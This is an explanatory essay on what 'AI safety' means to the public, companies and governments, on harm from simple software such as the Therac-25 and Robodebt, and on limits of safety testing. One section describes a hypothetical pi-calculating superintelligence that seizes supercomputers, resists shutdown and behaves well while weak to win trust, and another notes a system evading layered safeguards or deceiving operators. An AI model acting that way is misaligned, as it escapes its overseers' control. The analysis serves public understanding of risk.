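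People's views of AI seem to depend less on the tone of a description than on its content. In an experiment with 815 Americans, Hou, Hao and colleagues (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) gave most participants articles that described AI either in human terms, with systems that "think" and "make decisions", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, safety testing or most other topics. Another 97 participants, who read articles about catastrophic risks, came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if views had shifted as if they had not.

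That last result is less solid than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order. Some of the apparent shift could have occurred because the later questions were harder to agree with. Still, if half an hour of reading can change people's confidence in safety tests, many of them can't have had a firm opinion beforehand.

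### Safety as proof in advance

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in late September and early October 2025. Of these, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That includes the 30% of all respondents who chose "never". For expert-level AI, 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted to wait for proof.

If their answers are taken literally, the public is asking for far more than most researchers do. Soares would settle for a 50% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, and engineers ask for a tolerable level of risk. But the respondents picked the idea of proof from a list, and by "proven safe" they might mean the kind of evidence that regulators require for a new drug. About three-quarters of the sample liked the idea of regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Drug regulators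 approve medicines with known side effects, so many of these people may hold something close to the engineers' view.

Other answers in the survey suggest that people were agreeing with whatever sounded responsible. Their three favourite approaches are hard to reconcile: heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

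The sponsor also had an interest in the result. It released the survey alongside an open letter against superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to count everybody except the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible, including people who were unsure or were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The 64% figure is a fairer summary.

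Later polls by organisations without that interest show similar caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 73% said developing AI "safely and responsibly" mattered more for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said staying ahead mattered more (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

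None of these pollsters defined "safe", but the answers show that many Americans associate it with having evidence before a product is released and with someone other than the company judging whether it is safe. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the public's first choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI was international scientific organisations, with national government agencies close behind.

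### Why extinction moves so few people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extinction is a compelling campaign message for Americans, 73% of whom are concerned about human survival. The study, run in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans, used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw every message about three times on average.

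Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their best result was fourth out of six, among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The test measured what would push people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It didn't measure which risks they believed in. Because the method ranks messages against one another, one theme has to come last even if all six frighten everybody. In fact, Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to engage with a danger that they have never experienced, whereas anybody can imagine losing a job. (They work for organisations that want the public to demand stricter AI policy,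 so they were looking for messages that would work.)

People who reject extinction warnings don't necessarily think AI is safe. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed, and asked those who disagreed why. The most common reason, given by about 36% of them, was that other problems were more important, especially climate change. About 23% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of these expected it to do other harm. The study is from ChatGPT's first year, and opinion has moved since. It still suggests that people can't be sorted into those who fear AI and those who trust it, because most of those who disagreed objected to the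 ranking or to the word "extinction".

### The public and the people who build AI

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain the public's worry about AI, because many people who work on AI share it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry professionals who work on AI. In the public group, 83% judged AI's present effect on society to be negative, against 46% of the practitioners. For the future, the figures were 77% and 51%. The two groups largely agreed about where AI does good and where it does harm. They rated its effect on the reliability of information worst, which was also the leading complaint in the Civiqs survey.

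The sample was small and self-selected, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and survey-sharing sites. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. In the much larger Civiqs survey, 49% of Americans thought that AI was having a negative impact on the world, so the 83% is a poor guide to public opinion. The gap between the groups is more believable than either figure, since Loakman and Lin recruited both groups in much the same way.

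Bryson Gillette tried to measure knowledge directly, with a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz partly selected for people who were already worried, because some items tested whether they knew that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had been reading about the dangers of AI would have done well on those items, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that informed people worry more.

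### OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

American non-profits have to state their mission each year in a public tax return, and the wording in OpenAI's returns has changed. In the return for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By 2021 it planned to develop and deploy safe AI technology itself. The word "safely" first appeared in the return for 2022, where the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, the mission is one short sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without "safely" or the clause about financial return.

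In a 2026 article for The Conversation, Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, drew attention to the deletion. He connects it with OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional business and reads it as a sign that profit now takes priority over safety. OpenAI says its goal is unchanged.

OpenAI has a point, because since 2018 its charter has described the mission in almost exactly the same words as the new tax return, without "safely". The charter's next sentence promises to try to build safe AGI, and OpenAI has not withdrawn that promise. The change to the return is therefore weak evidence that the company's intentions have shifted. It does matter for accountability, because the tax authorities can use a non-profit's stated mission to judge whether it is keeping to its purpose, and critics can no longer point to the word "safely" in the mission on the return.

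Two companies founded by people who left OpenAI put safety closer to the centre of their public identity, in different ways. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024. Its founding announcement gives the company "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so "safe" describes the machine. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, as opposed to "trust and safety", internet companies' name for the teams that deal with scams, harassment and other abuse on their platforms. His definition excludes much of what the public complains about. A superintelligence that never threatened a city but helped fraudsters imitate people's relatives could be safe in Sutskever's sense, but the 8% in the Civiqs survey whose main worry was deepfakes and impersonation would call it unsafe.

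Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, calls itself an AI safety and research company. It says its mission is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". This mission covers much more than the behaviour of Anthropic's own products, since the transition could go wrong because of another company's model, a war or mass unemployment. It is also much harder to hold one company to. Safe Superintelligence would plainly have failed if it released a dangerous machine, but if the world's transition went badly, Anthropic could say that it had done its part and that others had not.

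### What governments include in "safety"

The broadest official use of "safety" is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, not only AGI, and sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of human control. Systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI, include effects on employment and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

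This list is closer to the public's than any company's mission is. It includes false output, criminal use, lost jobs and dependence, which were among the five most common complaints in the Civiqs survey. The 2025 edition also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition omits these to concentrate on emerging risks from the most capable systems.

Some national governments have been moving away from the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies continued to test advanced models. The new names mainly reflect a political judgement that "safety" had come to suggest policing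 what a chatbot may say.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an agreement on "super intelligence". Trump called it a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, the Associated Press and other outlets reported. The agreement is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

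These are commitments about how a company runs itself. They resemble the sense of "safe" that means a project is careful, and a company could keep all of them and still release a system that did great harm. An auditor can check that a firm followed its own procedures even when nobody knows whether the procedures are good enough. The day after the signing, Quinnipiac University published a poll that found 86% of Americans wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards. The accord provides some independence through the auditor, but it does not compel companies to meet such standards.

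### "Our AGI will be safe"

Suppose the head of an AI company says on television, "Our AGI will be safe." A viewer who shares the worries in the Civiqs survey will probably picture a better chatbot and take the statement as a promise that it won't make things up, help criminals or put her out of work. She may also assume that somebody independent has checked. She might not believe any of it, since 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

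A researcher who shares Soares's definition will take a company's statement about "safe AGI" as a claim about the odds of a billion deaths, and will be astonished that anyone can make it. Inside the company, the statement may mean that the system will cause no catastrophe, if the company thinks as Sutskever does, or only that the staff will take great care. An official who relies on the international report will expect evidence on a range of issues, from weapons to employment, while one who relies on the White House accord will want to know whether an audit has taken place.

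Suppose the AGI works as designed. It kills nobody, obeys its owners and passes its audits, and within three years it has replaced a million office workers. The company and the officials behind the accord can both say they kept their word. The viewer who lost her job will think the company broke its promise, and the wording of that promise does not rule out her interpretation.

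## Can an AI system be dangerous without being intelligent?

A computer program can do great harm without being intelligent if people give it control of something dangerous. In the 1980s, faulty software in a radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses. In the 2010s, an Australian government program that did little more than division pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts they did not owe. Most writing about the risks of AGI instead concerns machines that do harm because they are extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal. It is hard to define "AI risk" so that it covers both kinds of danger but not every faulty program.

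### Unfriendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" and set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). A Friendly AI has goals that lead it to benefit people. An "unfriendly" AI lacks such goals, but it doesn't have to be hostile. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. By 2016, when the introductory *Superintelligence FAQ* appeared, "Friendly AI" was just an informal name for research on what is now usually called alignment.

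In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily realise that it was doing something terrible and stop. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, which can vary independently. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out how to achieve goals, so an agent could be brilliant in this sense without caring about human welfare.

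The *Superintelligence FAQ* makes a similar point using the example of contraception. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand exactly what its designers intended without caring about it.

Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think any fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them. Even if they are right, a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without being fully rational in their sense. A more practical doubt is that the thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely it is. Language models learn from human writing, so the training that makes them capable also teaches them a lot about human values. The blog post *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model might still learn to use those values without adopting them, much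 as a company might display a rainbow to please its customers.

Writers usually cite the thesis to show that a highly intelligent AI could have terrible goals. It also implies that a stupid one could.

### Weak but unfriendly

AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. To predict the results of its actions, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. A program *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. No computer could carry out the full calculation. Researchers have built approximations that sample some of the possibilities, and one such approximation learned to play a version of Pac-Man.

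In a forum debate about whether anyone had yet discovered a dangerously unfriendly AI, one participant nominated AIXI, which is designed to pursue reward and gives no weight to human welfare. He offered to run an approximation on a university server, with access to the entire machine, and publish a record of its misbehaviour. But he predicted that not much would happen, because the program would have so little computing power. Another participant thought it would probably drop a rock on itself to see what happened, long before it learned to do anything dangerous. At worst, it might overwrite some files that somebody cared about.

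People who called AIXI unfriendly said it was harmless only because it lacked computing power. A critic wanted an example of a program actually doing something destructive while pursuing an innocent-looking goal, and objected that a program that barely runs didn't count. He was right that approximations of AIXI reveal little about what a powerful version would do, but they do show that a program can be completely indifferent to people and still be harmless because it can't do much.

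Someone else pointed out that any AI in control of a car is at least as dangerous as a bad driver. Someone replied that this is a separate danger, because failing at a job is unrelated to succeeding at a bad goal. A grid that plots capability against harm can include both dangers.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Not very capable** | A pocket calculator; an AIXI approximation playing Pac-Man | The software of a radiation machine that gives overdoses |
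| **Highly capable** | An AGI that shares human values | A superintelligence that seizes the world's computers to calculate more digits of pi |

The examples in the top row are real, and those in the bottom row are hypothetical. In the top row, whether a program does harm depends mostly on what people connect it to. If somebody gave the Pac-Man program permission to delete a hospital's records, it could do harm without any change to its code. In the bottom row, goals matter much more, because a highly capable system might find its own way to things it could damage. People who dismiss AI as too unsophisticated to do harm overlook the top right-hand cell, for which there is plenty of evidence.

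### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died of the effects, as Leveson and Turner describe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The software could miss a correction completed within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. As a result, one part of the machine moved into position for electrons while another kept its settings for X-rays, which require a much stronger beam. The screen showed "beam ready". Her patient, who died five months later, was due to receive 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.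 Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, or roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. The display showed that he had received too little, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, so the operator pressed the key to proceed.

The older Therac-20 had the same bug. The physicist Frank Borger noticed that a Therac-20 used to train students at the University of Chicago blew fuses whenever a new class arrived and began making unusual typing mistakes. The machine had separate protective circuits that stopped the beam from coming on with the wrong settings, so the error that killed people in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago. The manufacturer, AECL, had decided not to duplicate all of those hardware safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. The deaths occurred mainly because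 a fallible program controlled a lethal beam, with no independent safeguard to stop it.

Misplaced trust then allowed the accidents to continue. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. After the second accident, AECL altered the switches that sensed a turntable's position and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never reproduced the fault. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, believed the claim, so when a patient developed strange striped burns, they didn't suspect the machine and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. Experience also misled people, since the machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

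The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents up to that time had come from errors in the requirements, where the designers overlooked some situation. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls those too.

### Knight Capital

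Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated system for sending orders to the stock exchanges malfunctioned and spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that Knight didn't want. The trades ultimately cost the company more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped sending them when a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't test whether the old code still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers. The new software used the same on-off signal that had once activated the old code. When customers' orders reached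 the eighth server, the signal started the old code, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Speed turned this mistake into a disaster. A clerk who misunderstood his instructions and phoned in one wrong order a minute would have placed 45 in the same time, whereas Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC concluded that speed without adequate controls can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

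The system also had direct access to the market, and nothing automatically halted trading when the account that collected the unwanted shares exceeded its $2 million limit. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name, but nobody acted on them. Then, trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those too.

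### Robodebt

In July 2015 the Australian government began an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much welfare. It relied heavily on income averaging, which took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other six. He earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore assigns him an income of A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he truthfully reported earning nothing. He appears to have hidden A$13,000, and the government would demand some of his benefits back.

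Over four and a half years, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. That averages about A$4,300 each. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the scheme had little or no human oversight, and that a public inquiry linked it to at least three suicides. The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

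Speed contributed much less to the harm here than it did at Knight. The government could have switched the system off on any day of those four and a half years. The summary in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government carried on until November 2019. The damage came from scale and misplaced trust. An official who made the same mistake by hand would have wronged the people whose files she handled, while the automated system applied it to the whole country. Many people also assumed the demands were correct because they came from the government.

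Some of the damage, though not the suicides, was reversible. The government reduced the averaged debts to zero, and in June 2026 a court approved the last of several settlements. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than the unlawful debts.

### A crude program with nuclear weapons

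None of these programs could have killed millions of people, because nobody had connected them to anything that could. Suppose a government writes a ten-line program that launches its nuclear missiles whenever its sensors indicate an incoming attack. If the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one over ten years (3,650 days) is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%.

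Real warning systems have made such mistakes. In 1960 an American radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack that turned out to be the moon rising, and the people in charge correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had to react within seconds, too fast for anyone to check the warning. Many computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was supposed to prevent.

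The ten-line program would combine everything that went wrong in the three real cases. It would have access to terrible weapons, act faster than anyone could intervene, and affect the whole world. People would trust it when they shouldn't, and nobody could call the missiles back. The program would have no goals in any interesting sense and wouldn't understand what a missile is.

Some computer scientists argue that fear of superintelligence distracts from the more pressing problem of people overestimating machines. Someone who sees a program beat the world champion at Go may assume it is sensible in other ways too, and give it work it can't do. These scientists recommend building machines that recognise the limits of their own competence and ask for help. They made this argument when even the most impressive systems were narrow, and it is a weaker reason to ignore superintelligence now that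 general-purpose models exist. But it is even easier to overestimate a machine that can talk fluently about almost anything.

### Narrow and broad definitions of AI risk

If "AI risk" means the risk from a misaligned superintelligence, it excludes the nuclear program, even though that program could kill more people than any machine in history. If it means any harm that AI causes, what it covers depends on how AI is defined. None of the three real systems used machine learning. A definition loose enough to include them would also include the software in a lift and the formulas in a spreadsheet, so "AI risk" would just mean the risk of software failure.

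The EU's AI Act tries to draw a line. According to its preamble, a system that only carries out rules written by people is not AI. The ten-line program would therefore not be AI, whatever damage it did. If engineers replaced the ten lines with a small neural network trained on radar data, the program would become AI, though it might be no more intelligent and no more likely to start a war. (The Act doesn't apply to military systems in any case.)

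AI safety researchers have long argued about how broad the term "AI risk" should be. In one forum debate, a participant wanted it to mean only technical accidents, in which a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. He worried that a broader term would become a buzzword, make journalists think of *The Terminator*, and suggest that all work on "AI risk" was equally worthwhile. His opponent preferred to include every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent disaster. The opponent also argued that accidents and misuse could be hard to separate. For example, an AI might produce a persuasive but mistaken moral argument, and people who believed it might order the AI to do something terrible.

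Both sides had a point, but they were arguing about which harms to include, whereas the ten-line nuclear program raises the question of which systems to include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, for instance, covers all kinds of harm but only from AI systems, so it doesn't settle whether the program belongs.

### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger focus on an AI system's effects rather than its intelligence. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they should. They call a prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

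A system could meet these conditions without being an AGI. Critch and Krueger suggest it might be enough for a technology to operate without human help, to copy itself very quickly, or to be highly skilled at influencing people. Copying, at least, doesn't require much intelligence, since viruses can do it.

The definition works well for most of the earlier examples. The Therac-25, Knight's trading system and Robodebt were not prepotent, because people could and did switch them off. A superintelligence that took over the world's computers and successfully defended them would be prepotent. The ten-line program is harder to classify. A war might be a large enough transformation to count if it ended civilisation, but not if it destroyed a few cities. Whether the program would be responsible is also debatable, since the weapons would do the destroying and a frightened general could give the same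 order. It seems more natural to call the program and the arsenal together prepotent.

Nobody can tell whether a program is prepotent just by examining its code, which makes it harder for a company to certify a model. The ten-line program, for example, would be harmless on a laptop. But engineers face the same problem with every product, so they specify a use and an environment before calling it safe.

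A bigger limitation is that the threshold for prepotent AI is so high. An AI disaster that killed a hundred million people but left everyone else able to recover would not meet it. Critch and Krueger were trying to describe threats to human existence, and their term works well for that purpose, but it can't replace a general definition of dangerous AI.

### The case for treating intelligent systems separately

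Even if simple programs can be very dangerous, there are good reasons to treat intelligent ones as a separate problem. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates several of these reasons with a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible within a year. It can calculate a trillion digits with its own computer, but it could also spend time trying to take over a supercomputer 200 times as fast.

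Suppose the attempt takes a month, during which the system calculates nothing. If it succeeds, the system will spend the remaining 11 months at the higher speed and produce about 183 trillion digits. If it fails, the system will spend them at its old speed and produce about 0.92 trillion. The attempt therefore increases the expected number of digits if its chance of success is above about 1 in 2,200. If the owners would catch any failed attempt and switch the machine off for good, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 183. The same reasoning gives the system a motive to resist being switched off, since it can't calculate digits while it is off. It also gives the system a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its owners are more likely to give power to a machine they trust.

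The argument depends on the goal being open-ended. A system that only had to find the first hundred digits of pi would gain little from a second computer. The FAQ is also from 2016, and developers don't build today's language models to maximise one simple quantity. Still, any system that plans ahead and would benefit from more resources could have some of the same incentives.

Simple programs don't have motives of this kind. A physicist's search for the bug in the Therac-25 didn't make the bug harder to find. Robodebt lasted for years because officials kept it going, not because the software protected itself.

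Adding a second safeguard helps much more against accidents than against an intelligent system that wants to get past both. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, both will fail together only about once in a million times. A second safeguard is therefore an excellent defence against accidents, and the Therac-20 shows that it can save lives. But an intelligent system could study both safeguards, wait for a moment when both were weak, or persuade someone to turn them off, so one in a million would be a poor estimate of the risk.

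Engineers can list everything a simple program controls, and the list stays the same until somebody changes it. An intelligent system might add to the list itself by stealing a password or talking an employee into helping.

Irreversibility alone doesn't separate intelligent systems from simple ones. The usual argument that it does is that people can learn from the failures of simple systems, whereas a hostile superintelligence would allow no second attempt. People did get a second attempt with the Therac-25, which AECL eventually recalled and fitted with hardware safeguards. But the ten-line program's first serious error could be the last, even though the program can't adapt, conceal anything or gain access to anything new.

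Some people go further and expect the first AI able to destroy humanity to be only just capable enough. They compare it to humans, who may be close to the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation. They argue that the more control people hand over to machines, the less intelligence a machine needs to cause a catastrophe. Others reply that an AI able to kill everyone by its own efforts could probably also improve itself, so it wouldn't stay barely capable for long. The disagreement depends largely on how much access people will already have given to AI systems, because a system would need to be extremely intelligent if it had to build its own weapons, but not if it already controlled an arsenal.

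Intelligent systems deserve separate treatment because they might defeat precautions that work against simple ones. Simple systems might still cause large disasters.

### Dangerous AI in a world with safe AGI

Suppose a laboratory builds an AGI that is useful, does what people intend and passes every safety test anyone has proposed. On the same day, an air force elsewhere connects a small neural network to its nuclear missiles. The world is now in greater danger than the day before, even though the laboratory has achieved its goal.

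The AGI might be able to help by examining the air force's program and explaining how a false alarm would lead to a launch. But somebody would have to ask it, and then act on the answer. In 1986, AECL's engineers were still telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible, even after patients had suffered obvious radiation burns.

A worldwide ban on AGI wouldn't solve this problem either. It might stop people from building machines that could gain access to weapons on their own, which would be a large benefit if such machines are as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks. But people could still choose to give other machines access to weapons, and the air force could keep its program. Preventing that kind of disaster requires rules about what any machine may control, however intelligent it is. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision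 to use nuclear weapons.

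## Can a system with no fixed purpose be tested for safety?

The laboratory in that example had an AGI that passed every safety test anyone had proposed. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres think that no set of tests could show such a system to be safe. They made the argument in a 2024 paper, most of which traces the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Their point about testing doesn't depend on that history. It has four steps:

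1. Engineers test whether a product is safe for a stated use.
2. An AGI has no stated use, because its makers want it to be able to do anything.
3. So nobody can properly test whether an AGI is safe.
4. Developers should therefore build systems with a well-defined job.

In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres contrast systems with specific applications with "undefined systems like 'AGI'", which "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They apply the same reasoning to chatbots that people already use. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary named after the paper, quotes them as calling current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe".

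### What testers learn from a stated use

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. Its testers know that a failure is a missed case or a false alarm. They also know where to look for failures, so they can collect a few thousand X-rays from ordinary hospitals, have doctors confirm the diagnoses, and count the program's errors.

One customer might ask an AGI to translate a lease and another might ask it to diagnose a sick cow. Testers can't list all the tasks in advance, so they can't collect a representative sample of them or write down the right answers.

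Calling AGI "undefined" can mean that it has no agreed definition or that it has no fixed purpose. A laboratory can get around the first problem by choosing a definition, but that doesn't settle what the system will be used for. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for example, lists ten abilities but doesn't specify whether the system will teach children or trade shares. When the UC Davis School of Law's *#TeamHuman* announced a talk by Gebru, it described AGI as a system that can seemingly do "any task under any circumstance".

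"Unscoped and thus unsafe" goes too far, because a lack of proper tests makes a system's safety unknown but doesn't make the system dangerous. A commenter under *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* imagined a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard. If the standard had never existed, the rod would be just as strong and the car just as safe. The commenter added that using the rod without a standard would still be foolish, and far more so if the "rod" were part of a superintelligent AI. Not knowing whether a system is safe can be a good reason not to release it.

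### Safety in context

A stated use also matters because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe requires specifying where and how people will use it.

The main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into clicking a harmful link. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open a web page. The malicious content is all on the web page, which the model that wrote the email never sees. To guarantee that it never helps with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Likewise, a tester who had only the email couldn't mark it as a pass or a fail.

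Truthful writing can also be used to do harm. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as the scanners that already check emails for dangerous links.

The essay was mainly about misuse, and was written when most models saw only the text they were given. An AI agent that both writes the email and builds the fake web page has the context those models lacked. One reader of the essay argued that a machine as intelligent as a person should be able to work out what someone is using it for. But people often fail at this. A print shop might produce a fraudster's letterhead in good faith. Similarly, the fraudster could have one AI system write the email and another build the page.

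Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce some things in any context, such as sexual images of children. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The exceptions could be important for AGI. A system inclined to deceive its operators would be a worry almost anywhere, whether it was writing emails or running a power station, though the harm it could do would still depend on its access.

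### How many trials?

Even for one well-defined use, it takes a huge number of tests to show that failures are very rare. Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of occasions and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester then looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 trials.

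*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight sets of harmful requests, including StrongREJECT and AdvBench, that researchers use to test whether models refuse. The table adds a row for airlines' safety record, and any figures that the paper doesn't give were calculated with the same formulas.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 times would get a clean record |
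|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 1 in 105 | 73% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 1 in 174 | 59% |
| 2,100 (the largest of the eight) | 1 in 701 | 12% |
| 48 million | 1 in 16 million | Practically zero |

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers developers who give a model extra training on secure code, hoping to make a rare security flaw even less frequent. If neither the old version nor the new one fails in 2,000 attempts, the developers know that both failure rates are low, but not whether the training helped.

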